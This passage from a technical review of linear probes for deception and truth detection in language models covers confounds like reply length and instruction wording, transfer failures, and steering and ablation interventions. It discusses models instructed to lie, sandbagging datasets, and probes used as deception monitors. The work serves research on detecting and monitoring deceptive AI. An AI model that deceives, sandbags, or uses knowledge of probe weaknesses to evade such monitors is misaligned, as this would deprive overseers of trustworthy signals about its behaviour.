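A lie detector for Mistral-7B illustrates a limit of the difference of means that more data cannot remove. The detector caught lies the model was asked to tell, but it also flagged fiction and correct answers to coding questions. To reduce these false positives, its developer added fiction to the honest class. A difference of means computed from the enlarged data could no longer tell facts from lies, but logistic regression on the same data separated lies from both facts and fiction.

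For example, suppose the average activation is (0, 0) for lies, (1, 0) for facts and (−1, 4) for fiction. With only facts and lies, the difference of means is δ = (1, 0). This vector gives lies a score of 0, facts 1 and fiction −1, so fiction looks more dishonest than lies. Adding as much fiction as facts to the honest class moves that class's mean to (0, 2).

| Probe vector | Lies | Facts | Fiction |
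|---|---|---|---|
| Old difference of means, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| New difference of means, (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fitted vector, (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The new difference of means separates fiction from the other text but gives facts and lies the same score. The vector (2, 1) separates both kinds of honest text from lies because it is perpendicular to (−2, 4), the difference between fiction and facts. That difference is now within the honest class, so logistic regression and the covariance correction can discount it.

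The improvement on Mistral-7B was narrow. The new detector stopped flagging fiction but still flagged reasoning and code, which were missing from the added examples.

### What the covariance explains

In the earlier worked example, the covariance correction failed when an unrelated feature changed direction in new data. It can also fail when only the sizes of the variances change.

Suppose that δ = (1, 1) and that the within-class variances in the training data are 4 for the first entry and 0.25 for the second. The corrected vector is (0.25, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second entry. Now suppose that new data has the same gap but the variances are swapped, so the second entry is the noisier one. With Gaussian classes, the AUROCs are as follows.

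| Probe vector | Training distribution | New data |
|---|---|---|
| δ = (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Σ⁻¹δ = (0.25, 4) | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The medical results follow the same pattern. An activation entry that hardly varies in textbook prose may vary a lot in clinical shorthand, and a fitted probe that relied on its stability would then be less accurate. The correction should help with the instruction conflicts, because the test examples had the same mixture of conflicts as the training examples.

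Estimating Σ is a separate problem. Suppose that the activations are Gaussian with d entries, that we know δ exactly, and that we estimate Σ from n examples. The squared ratio of gap to spread is then, on average, only about

1 − d/n

of what the true Σ would give. Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, two of the models that Mallen and Belrose used, have activations of 4,096 numbers. The training set also had 4,096 examples, so the formula leaves almost nothing unless the software stabilises the estimate. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, the probes had 400 examples for activations of 5,120 numbers, too few for Σ to have an inverse at all.

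Reducing the activations to 64 components, as Yao and colleagues did, makes the estimate much easier. The formula gives 98% for their 3,200 Twitter training examples and 83% for their 384 from Reddit. The loss on Reddit would lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.83, which may partly explain why logistic regression had a smaller advantage there. However, the formula applies to the corrected direction and is only a rough guide to logistic regression.

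Some results don't fit. In the instruction conflicts, the corrected direction beat logistic regression, even though estimating Σ from 5,000 examples with activations of 4,096 numbers would leave only 18% of the squared ratio. The researchers may have estimated Σ from more examples than the 5,000 they used for logistic regression, or the ideal separation may have been so large that a small share of it was enough.

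The result in Convincing Game is harder to explain, because the fitted probe did much better than δ on a transfer test. A confound may have varied within the training classes and reversed in the test data, which would hurt δ more than the fitted probe. None of the papers above reports how the covariance changed between training and test data, so the covariance argument is an inference in each case.

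### How much the training prompts matter

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) kept logistic regression fixed and varied almost everything else in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, sets of statements, layers and choices of tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in performance came from each of these four factors.

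The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements.

The result clearly shows that wording matters, but the percentages depend on the range of options the researchers tried. They compared only three layers, from about halfway to three quarters of the way through the model. Depth mattered much more in Moustafa and colleagues' experiment, where the logistic probe's AUROC on Harm-Pressure Choice fell from 0.64 at 20% depth to 0.31 at 66%.

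The direction of δ can also change considerably between layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed δ for 17 concepts in 29 models and compared its direction at the first and last layers of the region where each model forms the concept. The average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.285, which is too low to be explained by noise in the estimates, since noise alone would give about 0.97.

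The medical study more directly compares the effects of changing the estimator and changing the training data. Switching from logistic regression to the difference of means raised the AUROC on clinical notes by 0.070, while keeping logistic regression but training on a mixture of all four styles raised it by an average of 0.079. Changing the dataset had a larger effect than either, lowering the AUROC of the textbook-trained logistic probe by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, another medical exam dataset.

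Mishra and colleagues then had Claude rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.56, but it rose to 0.73 when Claude rewrote the answers as well. Claude had also written the training answers, so the probe may depend partly on how Claude words right and wrong answers. Neither estimator can remove this dependence if the wording matches the label throughout the training data.

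The same estimator can also rank different examples highest when the training set changes. Yao and colleagues computed one difference of means from the Twitter questions and another from the Reddit questions, then ranked the Reddit questions with both. Rhetorical questions that organise a long argument ranked higher with the Reddit vector, while short remarks such as "Wait, what?" ranked higher with the Twitter vector. The top 1% of examples averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit vector and 126 for the Twitter vector. Even so, probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other.

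### A separate probe for each type of deception

If the training prompt determines what a probe detects, researchers may do better with several specialised probes than with one general probe. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a psychological taxonomy, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and seven control pairs for behaviour that isn't deceptive. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. The table compares the standard instruction pair with the best pair from the taxonomy on five of these datasets.

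| Test dataset | Standard pair | Best taxonomy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The average gain across all ten datasets was 0.108. The best pair was often one that a person might have chosen. For instance, the pair about lying under pressure did best on MASK's known facts, where the prompts pressure the model to lie.

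However, the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset using its test scores, which exaggerates the gain. If twenty probes were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.056 too high on average. The real errors are correlated because all the probes are tested on the same examples, so the exaggeration is probably smaller.

*One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, a later version of the study, more carefully describes the gain of 0.108 as what an oracle could achieve after the fact, and reports a gain of only 0.032 for the best single probe. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type of deception in advance could achieve the larger gain, but the type is seldom known in ordinary monitoring. Running all the specialised probes at once would avoid having to choose one, but each extra probe adds false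 alarms.

The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also gave similar scores, with pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the 16 prompts produced fewer than 16 distinct directions. A few probes might therefore be enough, although the correlations come from one layer of one model.

### Choosing which components to use

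Selecting principal components is another way to change what a probe transfers. Suppose that e₁, e₂ and so on are the principal components of the within-class variation, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and that δₖ is the part of δ along component k. We can write the vectors in this section as

w = Σₖ gₖ δₖ eₖ,

where Σₖ means a sum over the components, and the factors gₖ decide how much of each to keep. The difference of means has gₖ = 1 throughout. The covariance correction has gₖ = 1/λₖ, and a penalty changes this to roughly 1/(λₖ + c). Selecting components sets some of the factors to zero.

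The covariance correction sets the factors using only the training variances, which can't show which components will still represent the concept in another dataset. A component that cleanly separates the training classes may represent a quirk of their format.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested subspace selection with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three deception datasets outside the probe's training data. Probes restricted to a small set of the training data's principal components performed almost as well as probes trained on the test datasets. The components that a normal probe weighted most heavily appeared to represent surface features of its training data, while other components seemed to represent the same contrast more abstractly.

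The right components are hard to find without labels from the new dataset. In the study, a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, and judged whether the component looked like a form of deception that would transfer. Using the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on a test about reporting insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. This approach uses a judgement about what each component means, which neither estimator has.

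Keeping only the components with the most variance does not have the same effect. When Yao and colleagues reduced activations to their top 64 components, the AUROC of the difference of means changed by less than one percentage point. Those components presumably contained most of δ, including any confounds.

### Transfer in small models

A 2026 replication shows that the dataset can affect results much more than the choice of estimator usually does. It used three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception study, on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. It first recalculated the nine published AUROCs from the released scores and matched all of them. It then trained logistic probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and tested each probe on all three datasets.

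On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The mean over the 30 transfers to a different dataset was 0.468. The worst transfer was from role-playing to sandbagging, where the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52, so their failure was mostly a lack of signal rather than a consistent reversal.

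The role-playing data are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so a probe could have learned features of one format that mean something different in the other. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests an easy shortcut, though the replication did not identify one.

These results do not contradict the high scores for the 70-billion-parameter model. The small models only read responses that the large model had written, so their activations need not contain any intention to deceive. The experiment also used only logistic regression, so it can't show whether the difference of means would have transferred better.

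Reversing the sign of the role-playing probes would raise their AUROCs on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84. But someone using these probes as monitors would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the sign was wrong.

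## Tests that tell a concept from a dataset artefact

Researchers can test for confounds before they rely on a probe, but no single test establishes what the probe detects. Each test rules out a particular alternative explanation for a high score, and a probe can pass most of them and still detect something other than the concept it is named after.

### Surface baselines

The easiest test is to predict the same labels from surface features of the data instead of activations. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations contain anything more than those features.

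In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the covariance-corrected probe beat the surface baseline by 17 points of balanced accuracy. Comparing the probe with chance instead would have overstated the gain as 47 points. The gain over the surface baseline was 20 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

A stronger baseline, with an entry for every combination of conflict type and side, might have narrowed the gap. This one adds up a separate effect for each feature of the prompt. If Llama always writes prose when one side asks for prose and the other for JSON, the winner depends on the combination of conflict type and side, and a sum of separate effects can't represent such patterns for 41 conflicts at once.

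*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with classifiers that see only the text. The probes use the last prompt token to predict three things about a request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing gives 12.5%. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

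| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |

The last column covers 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, but gives the number in the question, so the agent has nothing to look up. The probe's lead over the baselines grew to more than 20 points on these requests, but this overstates the probe's quality, because text classifiers were bound to do badly on requests written to mislead them. The probe also fell from 94% to 60%, which shows that it too depends on wording.

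A probe that beats a baseline may still rely partly on the baseline's features. Researchers can measure what the probe's score adds by putting it in a regression with those features. *UMAS* (2026) applied this test to an uncertainty score rather than a probe. The score predicts whether a system of several language models has answered correctly. Adding it to a regression on response length and log probability raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average, and the gain was significant in 14 of 20 settings.

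### Shuffled labels and control tasks

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the entire procedure. Accuracy in *How Language Models Choose Sides* then fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. This result rules out both luck and any programming error that would produce a high score whatever the labels.

The repetition has to include the choice of layer, because picking the best layer inflates the score. With 100 test examples per class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of 80 independent layers would score about 0.60 on average. The inflation is smaller in real models because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

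Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to every confound. A deception probe that relies only on reply length would fall to 0.5 as well, so the test can't detect that confound.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* proposed a different control for probes that predict grammatical properties such as part of speech. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity may be accurate on the real task because it can memorise words.

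To check whether a deception probe has memorised questions, the equivalent control is to give each question a random label and test the probe on new replies to the same questions. An ordinary shuffle would miss this memorising because it gives different labels to replies that share a question. Recognising the question then no longer helps, so the shuffled score is 0.5 even if memorised questions inflated the real one. High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds such as length, which predicts the real labels but not the random ones.

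### Keeping related examples together

Splitting the data by group instead of by row protects more directly against memorised items. If a dataset has five replies to each of 400 questions and a random fifth of the replies forms the test set, about 99.8% of the test replies share a question with at least one training reply. When each question appears with only one label, a probe that recognises questions will look like a probe for the label.

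In the evaluation-framing data of Li and colleagues, 1,000 rows contained only 700 distinct requests. In their repaired study, they keep all copies of a request on the same side of the split, both for testing and for choosing the penalty. Choo and colleagues also reserve five of their 25 subject domains for testing.

Splitting the data by request tests the probe on new requests, and splitting by domain tests it on new subjects. Jayabahu split by template in the harder version of the secret-bit game, where the model has to work out the bit from a comparison. A probe fitted on two of the four templates recovered the bit on the other two with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. All four templates require the same comparison, so this is little evidence about other kinds of inference.

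A cue that runs through every group, such as the item numbers in Li and colleagues' data, survives any such split.

### Holding length constant

If researchers can measure a confound, they can compare only examples with similar amounts of it. *UMAS* divides responses into four bands by length, computes the AUROC within each band and averages the results. The paper's uncertainty score still had an AUROC of 0.69, and its lead over the best competing method narrowed from 0.12 to 0.08.

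The AUROC of length alone fell from 0.66 to 0.56. It would have fallen to 0.50 if the bands had removed length differences completely, but responses within a band still vary in length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), which studies scores computed from a model's attention, therefore increases the number of bands until the correlation between score and length is below 0.10 in each one, while keeping at least 25 pairs of one positive and one negative per band. It then uses regression to remove what length still predicts within the bands.

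Regression can also show that a confound accounts for all of a signal's predictive power. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to maths problems. The count predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.807. After output length was regressed out, the AUROC fell to 0.474, so the count had worked only because it rose with length. Dividing the count by length was a weaker correction and left an AUROC of 0.611. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside any new signal.

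With a probe, the regression can be applied to the activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict from the prompt whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests. It then used linear regression to remove the part of each activation entry that prompt length could predict. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible classifiers given only the length also fell well short of the probe.

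The additive model shows what this correction does to the difference of means. Let t be the concept vector, f the length vector, and ρ the correlation between the label and length. Regressing each activation on length gives the coefficient

β = f + t · Cov(y, z) / Var(z),

where y is the label and z the length. The coefficient includes some of the concept because longer replies are more often positive. Subtracting the predicted part from every activation changes the difference of means from t + Δf to

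δ′ = (1 − ρ²) t.

In the earlier deception example, where 75% of deceptive replies and 25% of honest ones were long, ρ is 0.5. Regressing out length changes the difference of means from (1, 1.5) to (0.75, 0). It now points in the right direction, but its component along the concept is a quarter smaller. At ρ = 1 no difference remains, as in the reasoning benchmarks of Sahoo and colleagues. A probe that still works after the regression therefore has support beyond reply length. If it fails, the regression may have removed the concept along with the confound.

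A linear regression also misses curved relationships. If both very short and very long replies tended to be honest, length could predict the label even with a correlation of zero. Splitting the replies into narrow length bands would handle this case.

### Matched pairs and crossed designs

Topics and instructions have no natural scale, so they are easier to balance when building the dataset. Choo and colleagues wrote 210 families of requests. Each family is set in one scenario and has one request from each of the eight classes, so the scenario can't predict the class.

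Randomising a factor serves the same purpose when it has too many levels to cross. Jayabahu's game used random letter codes, and the correlation between the prescribed answer and the alphabetical order of its letter was between −0.048 and −0.012 in the main experiments, so a probe could gain almost nothing from the letter.

Like all contrast pairs, these designs cancel only what the two sides share. Any other difference between the sides remains, such as the instruction that made one reply a lie. The two-by-two format experiment had the same weakness because it balanced format but not source.

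Balancing a confound in the test set also understates how much a probe depends on it. In the deception example, the original difference-of-means probe scores 0.64 on balanced data, which could be mistaken for a weak but valid probe, but only 0.36 when the confound's correlation with the label is reversed. Reversed test sets, like those that revealed the compliance confound in lie probes, are therefore a harder test, but each one covers only the confound its builder thought of.

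Another kind of test set leaves out the concept being probed. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote statements about invented places, drugs and words, for example that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. The model can't have learned whether such statements are true, but a truth probe based on the difference of means still confidently classified them as true or false.

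Part of this failure comes from the probe's design, because a single score has no separate region for "neither". The probe could still have placed the invented statements near its threshold. An AUROC computed only on true and false statements can't reveal this problem, which would cause false alarms in a monitor.

### Removing the confound's direction

Researchers can also delete a confound's direction from the activations, recompute the probe and score it again. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this for a difference-of-means probe that separates specious claims about methodology from plausible ones in OLMo 3.1 32B. The specious claims were shorter in all three subject domains, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.81 within domains. With a length direction removed, the probe still had an average AUROC of 0.79 when trained in one domain and tested in another.

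That is good evidence against length as the full explanation, but deleting one direction may not remove all the information about length. The deleted direction came from a regression that predicts length from the activations. As with any fitted probe, the weights that predict best can differ from the direction in which activations change as length increases. A simple check is to train a new length predictor on the edited activations. If it still works, a probe could also still be using length.

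Jayabahu applied the method to the output, removing the direction the model uses to select between its two possible answers. After refitting, one truth probe's score went from 0.998 to 0.997, and another's stayed at 0.000. The below-chance result therefore did not depend on that direction, although other features could still encode the prescribed answer.

### Deliberately wrong probes

The image experiment in *Probing the Probes* also suggests a way to test for unidentified confounds, which is to train a second probe on the standard probe's false positives instead of real examples. In that experiment, the second probes were nearly as accurate as the standard ones. The average cosine similarity between the second and standard probes was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together.

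For a deception probe, a researcher would collect honest replies that the probe wrongly flags, train a second probe to separate them from ordinary honest replies, and test the second probe on real deception. If it does nearly as well as the first, a probe can reach a high AUROC without being trained on any examples of deception.

Even when a probe is good, a second probe trained on its false positives can also classify well. Suppose a horse probe reads only the network's own estimate of whether a horse is present. Its false positives would be pictures where that estimate is too high, such as pictures of donkeys. A second probe trained on those pictures would recover the same estimate and classify horses well. Similar accuracy therefore shows that accuracy alone can't validate a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe relies on backgrounds.

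Examining what drives a probe's score gives more specific evidence. In *Probing the Probes*, the images that most strongly activated the car probe included roads and vegetation. Many building probes gave weight to the upper corners of the image, possibly detecting sky there. Subtracting the car probe's component along the false-positive vector made the road and vegetation features much less prominent.

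Because the probe has a cosine of 0.62 with the false-positive vector, this subtraction removes 38% of the probe's squared length. Some of the removed part may belong to the concept, since the false-positive vector can contain the concept too. The researchers note that adding the false positives to the training data as negatives might work better.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare a probe's score across prompts, checkpoints or models. They can use the same vector for all conditions or fit a new one for each, and the choice can reverse the conclusion.

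Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the system prompt telling the model to deceive rivals, keeping the weights fixed. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on ally trials under one version and kept it frozen for the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu fitted a new probe on each version's ally trials, then scored both probes on the same rival trials.

| Rival trials, 14 prompt versions | Refitted probes | Frozen probe |
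|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC | 0.080 | 0.875 |
| Highest AUROC | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Version with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |

In the version with the largest gap, both probes classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual validation data gave no reason to prefer either one. A researcher with only the refitted scores might have concluded that some prompts made the model hide the truth.

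Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in refitted AUROCs. Two versions made the model lie to 80.3% and 80.5% of rivals, but their refitted AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of versions with similar lying rates, the median difference in refitted AUROC was 0.335. For the frozen probe, it was 0.025 across the ten pairs where both versions had scores.

In the additive model, difference-of-means probes can produce such a gap. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activation and the prescribed answer adds (0, α), where α depends on the prompt. A probe fitted on ally trials is then (1, α), and its gap on rival trials is 1 − α². A probe fitted at α = 0.5 and then frozen has a gap of 1 − 0.5α on rival trials under another prompt. At α = 1.2, the refitted probe's gap is −0.44 and the frozen probe's is +0.40. Both probes still separate the ally trials, with gaps of 2.44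 and 1.60 respectively. Jayabahu used logistic probes and did not test this account.

A frozen probe can fail on a new version of a task even when a refitted probe succeeds. Jayabahu also took probes fitted on both allies and rivals in the simple game, where the prompt states the bit, and applied them to the version where a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B has to infer it. The AUROC fell as low as 0.282, but refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting both the frozen score, which shows whether one vector works everywhere, and the refitted score, which shows whether any linear probe can recover the label.

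### The eleven-part contract

Li and colleagues at Fujitsu tried to combine many of these tests into a fixed procedure with eleven parts. Eight concern prediction, two concern interventions on the model, and the last records robustness without a pass mark. The table shows the eight predictive parts and the verdicts for the original audit.

| Part | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples express the concept, without placeholders or near-empty categories | Partial |
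| Layer | Chosen layer at 25 to 80% of the model's depth | Pass |
| Shortcut | Paraphrasing lowers the AUROC by less than 0.15 | Pass |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on new categories of harm | Pass |
| Length | Score changes by at most 0.05 when lengths match, or regression removes length | Partial |
| Natural text | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real user conversations | Partial |
| Input only | Probe beats a classifier on the input embeddings by at least 0.10 | Pass |
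| Shuffled labels | AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 | Pass |

Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds before the final runs but describe them as practical choices. Passing a test is evidence only about the features that the test changed. The probes passed the shortcut test despite the item numbers because the test did not change those numbers.

Several parts of the contract were added in response to mistakes. A loading error once filled the examples with placeholder text, and a probe scored perfectly by detecting the placeholder. In another case, the safety classifier used for comparison had also supplied the labels, so its AUROC was 1.00 by construction. A reversed scale made the probe for Qwen3-8B appear to beat a large judge model by 0.818, when the correct lead was 0.030.

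The audit's main finding is that recognising a harmful request differs from predicting an unsafe reply. On harmful requests, the probes' average AUROC was 0.98 and that of a pool of three safety classifiers was 0.90. On unsafe replies, the probes scored 0.83 and the classifiers 0.84. Both comparisons favour the probes somewhat, because Li and colleagues used the evaluation data to pick the best of three probe types for each model.

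Detecting harmful requests is different from predicting unsafe replies because models refuse many harmful requests. In the repaired study, 500 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, but Llama replied unsafely only 49 times. If all 49 of those replies were to harmful requests, a perfect detector of harmful requests, which gave every harmful request one score and every harmless request a lower one, would have an AUROC of only 0.76 for unsafe replies. Among the harmful requests alone, its AUROC would be 0.5.

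The probe that Li and colleagues trained directly on unsafe replies did much better. Its AUROC for Llama was 0.983 (95% interval 0.967 to 0.995). On harmful requests alone, the AUROC was 0.973 for Llama, 0.898 for Gemma, 0.850 for Qwen and 0.810 for Mistral.

The probe may still only recognise particular kinds of harmful request. If Llama answered one category of request unsafely far more often than the rest, the probe would score well just by identifying the category. Splitting the data by exact request doesn't prevent this, because every category still appears in both the training and test sets. Scoring the probe separately within each category would test for this.

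In separate robustness tests of the original probes, Li and colleagues deliberately perturbed the activations, which reversed the ranking in all ten configurations they tried.

The contract also includes a check of the labels. For a scenario about sycophancy, three judge models had an average agreement of only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of them agreed well with each other (0.80) but poorly with the third. If the labels are in doubt, no test can establish that a probe detects sycophancy.

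### One deception probe through the tests

Suppose a researcher asks a model 400 questions, five times each. The system prompt tells the model to deceive the user on a random half of the questions and to be honest on the rest. The model always obeys. Three quarters of the deceptive replies are long, compared with a quarter of the honest ones. The researcher uses the difference between the class means as the probe.

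Unknown to the researcher, deception adds (0.6, 0, 0) to the activation, a long reply adds (0, 3, 0), and an instruction to deceive adds (0, 0, 0.8). Noise adds a variance of 0.25 to each entry. The difference of means is then

δ = (0.6, 1.5, 0.8).

The results for the random split and the new system prompt below are assumptions, and the others follow from this model.

| Test | AUROC | What the researcher may claim |
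|---|---|---|
| Random split of replies | 0.91 | The vector separates the replies in this dataset. |
| Length alone | 0.75 | The probe does better than length, but may also use it. |
| Shuffled labels, 200 test replies per class | 0.44 to 0.56 in 95% of shuffles | The separation isn't luck. |
| Split by question | 0.86 | The probe works on new questions of the same kind. |
| Replies of equal length | 0.78 | Something besides length separates the classes. |
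| Length correlation reversed | 0.36 | Length dominates the vector, so it isn't a usable deception probe. |
| Second probe, trained on false alarms | 0.75 | Much of the score is available without any examples of deception. |
| Length direction removed | 0.92 | A new vector separates the classes without using length. |
| Lies and honest replies under the same instruction | 0.69 | Part of the new vector follows deception and not the instruction. |
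| Recomputed within each instruction | 0.80 | The latest vector separates lies from honest replies with length and instruction held constant. |
| New system prompt | 0.77 frozen, 0.79 refitted | The same vector also works under that prompt. |

Even if the researcher had never thought of length, the false alarms would have revealed its influence. With a threshold halfway between the class means, the original probe flags 24% of honest replies, and nearly all of those flagged are long. The second probe is therefore almost purely a length detector, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.83.

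Removing length raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92, because length was also adding errors. Although the probe also scores 0.92 on the reversed data, its vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and more than half of the gap between the classes comes from the instruction. No further analysis of the original replies could reveal this, because every deceptive reply there followed an instruction to deceive.

The researcher has to collect lies told without an instruction to lie and honest replies given despite one. On these two groups, the probe usually scores the honest replies above the lies, with an AUROC of 0.35. Averaging the difference between lies and honest replies within each instruction condition gives the deception vector, (0.6, 0, 0).

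The final AUROC of 0.80 is lower than the initial 0.91, but it supports a much stronger claim. That claim is still limited to these kinds of question and lie. If the lies are also less probable than the honest replies in all of the researcher's data, likelihood could explain the 0.80 just as well as deception.

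## Whether the model uses the direction: steering and ablation

A probe that passes such tests shows that researchers can read a property from a model's activations. It does not show that adding or removing the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour. Even if behaviour does change, the model may not use that direction to produce its normal output. The change may occur only because the direction overlaps with another one that the model uses, or because the intervention pushes the activations to values that never occur in ordinary text.

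The standard interventions are steering and ablation. For a vector u of length 1, they are

steering: x′ = x + a u,

ablation: x′ = x − (u · x) u,

where a sets the strength. Steering shows what a push along u does. Ablation deletes whatever the activation already contains along u, so it shows whether the model depends on that part.

### The safest direction to add

Suppose that a later part of the model computes a score β · x + α from the activation x. Adding the vector a u to the activation changes this score by a(β · u). If researchers knew β, they would push along β itself. EleutherAI proved in its maximin theorem that, when β is unknown, the unit vector u with the largest worst-case value of β · u points along δ.

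The theorem assumes that the model's score, used as a predictor of the given labels, has a lower loss than the best constant. By the half-space theorem, β · δ is then positive. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Write β = bδ + v, with v perpendicular to δ. Since β · δ is positive, so is b.
2. The assumption does not restrict the direction of v.
3. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some possible v points against it strongly enough to make β · u negative.
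4. If u points along δ, the v term vanishes and β · u = b|δ|, which is positive.

In the earlier example with δ = (4, 1), both (1, −1) and (0, 1) were useful probes. If the model reads (0, 1), adding (1, −1) lowers its score. Adding δ raises the score whether the model reads (1, −1) or (0, 1).

The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size. Averaging a useful score with the best constant gives a score that still beats the constant but responds less to δ, so the change can be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem also assumes that the model's readout is linear, but the layers after an edit are nonlinear.

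EleutherAI designed the theorem for imperfect labels, such as truth labels that reflect human misconceptions. Even if the model relies on a different concept that correlates with the labels, adding δ still moves that concept's score in the intended direction. For the same reason, adding δ also moves the score of any confound that predicts the labels better than a constant does.

### The Marks and Tegmark interventions

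Marks and Tegmark provided the best-known early evidence that δ changes outputs more than logistic-regression weights do. To find activations that influence a model's verdict on a statement, they first copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, at one layer and token position at a time. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation.

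They then gave the models two labelled Spanish translations and a third to judge as TRUE or FALSE. They added a probe's vector to that group of activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They measured how much of the normal gap in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) between true and false statements the edit closed. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model judged false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally does false ones.

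| Training data and vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, δ | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, δ | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than", logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
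| "Larger than", δ | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", δ | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text, logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text, δ | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Across the four truth datasets, the average effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.72 for δ and 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79, so most of δ's advantage disappeared. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, reproduced the effect of the δ intervention for cities and negations to within 0.03.

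The scaling of the vectors may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moves its own probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For δ, this means adding δ itself. A logistic vector's scaled length is |δ| times the cosine of its angle with δ. At 75 degrees, roughly the angle that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured in two other models, the logistic vector would be a quarter as long as δ.

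Another part of δ's advantage is almost automatic. If the model uses β · x, then for any β, adding δ to the negative examples raises their average score by β · δ, which is exactly the gap between the two classes' average scores. In the earlier deception example, δ was (1, 1.5), with 1 from deception and 1.5 from reply length. The covariance-corrected vector was about (4, 0.77), which becomes (1.24, 0.24) when scaled by the same rule.

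| What the model reads | Gap between the classes | Shift from adding δ | Shift from adding the corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
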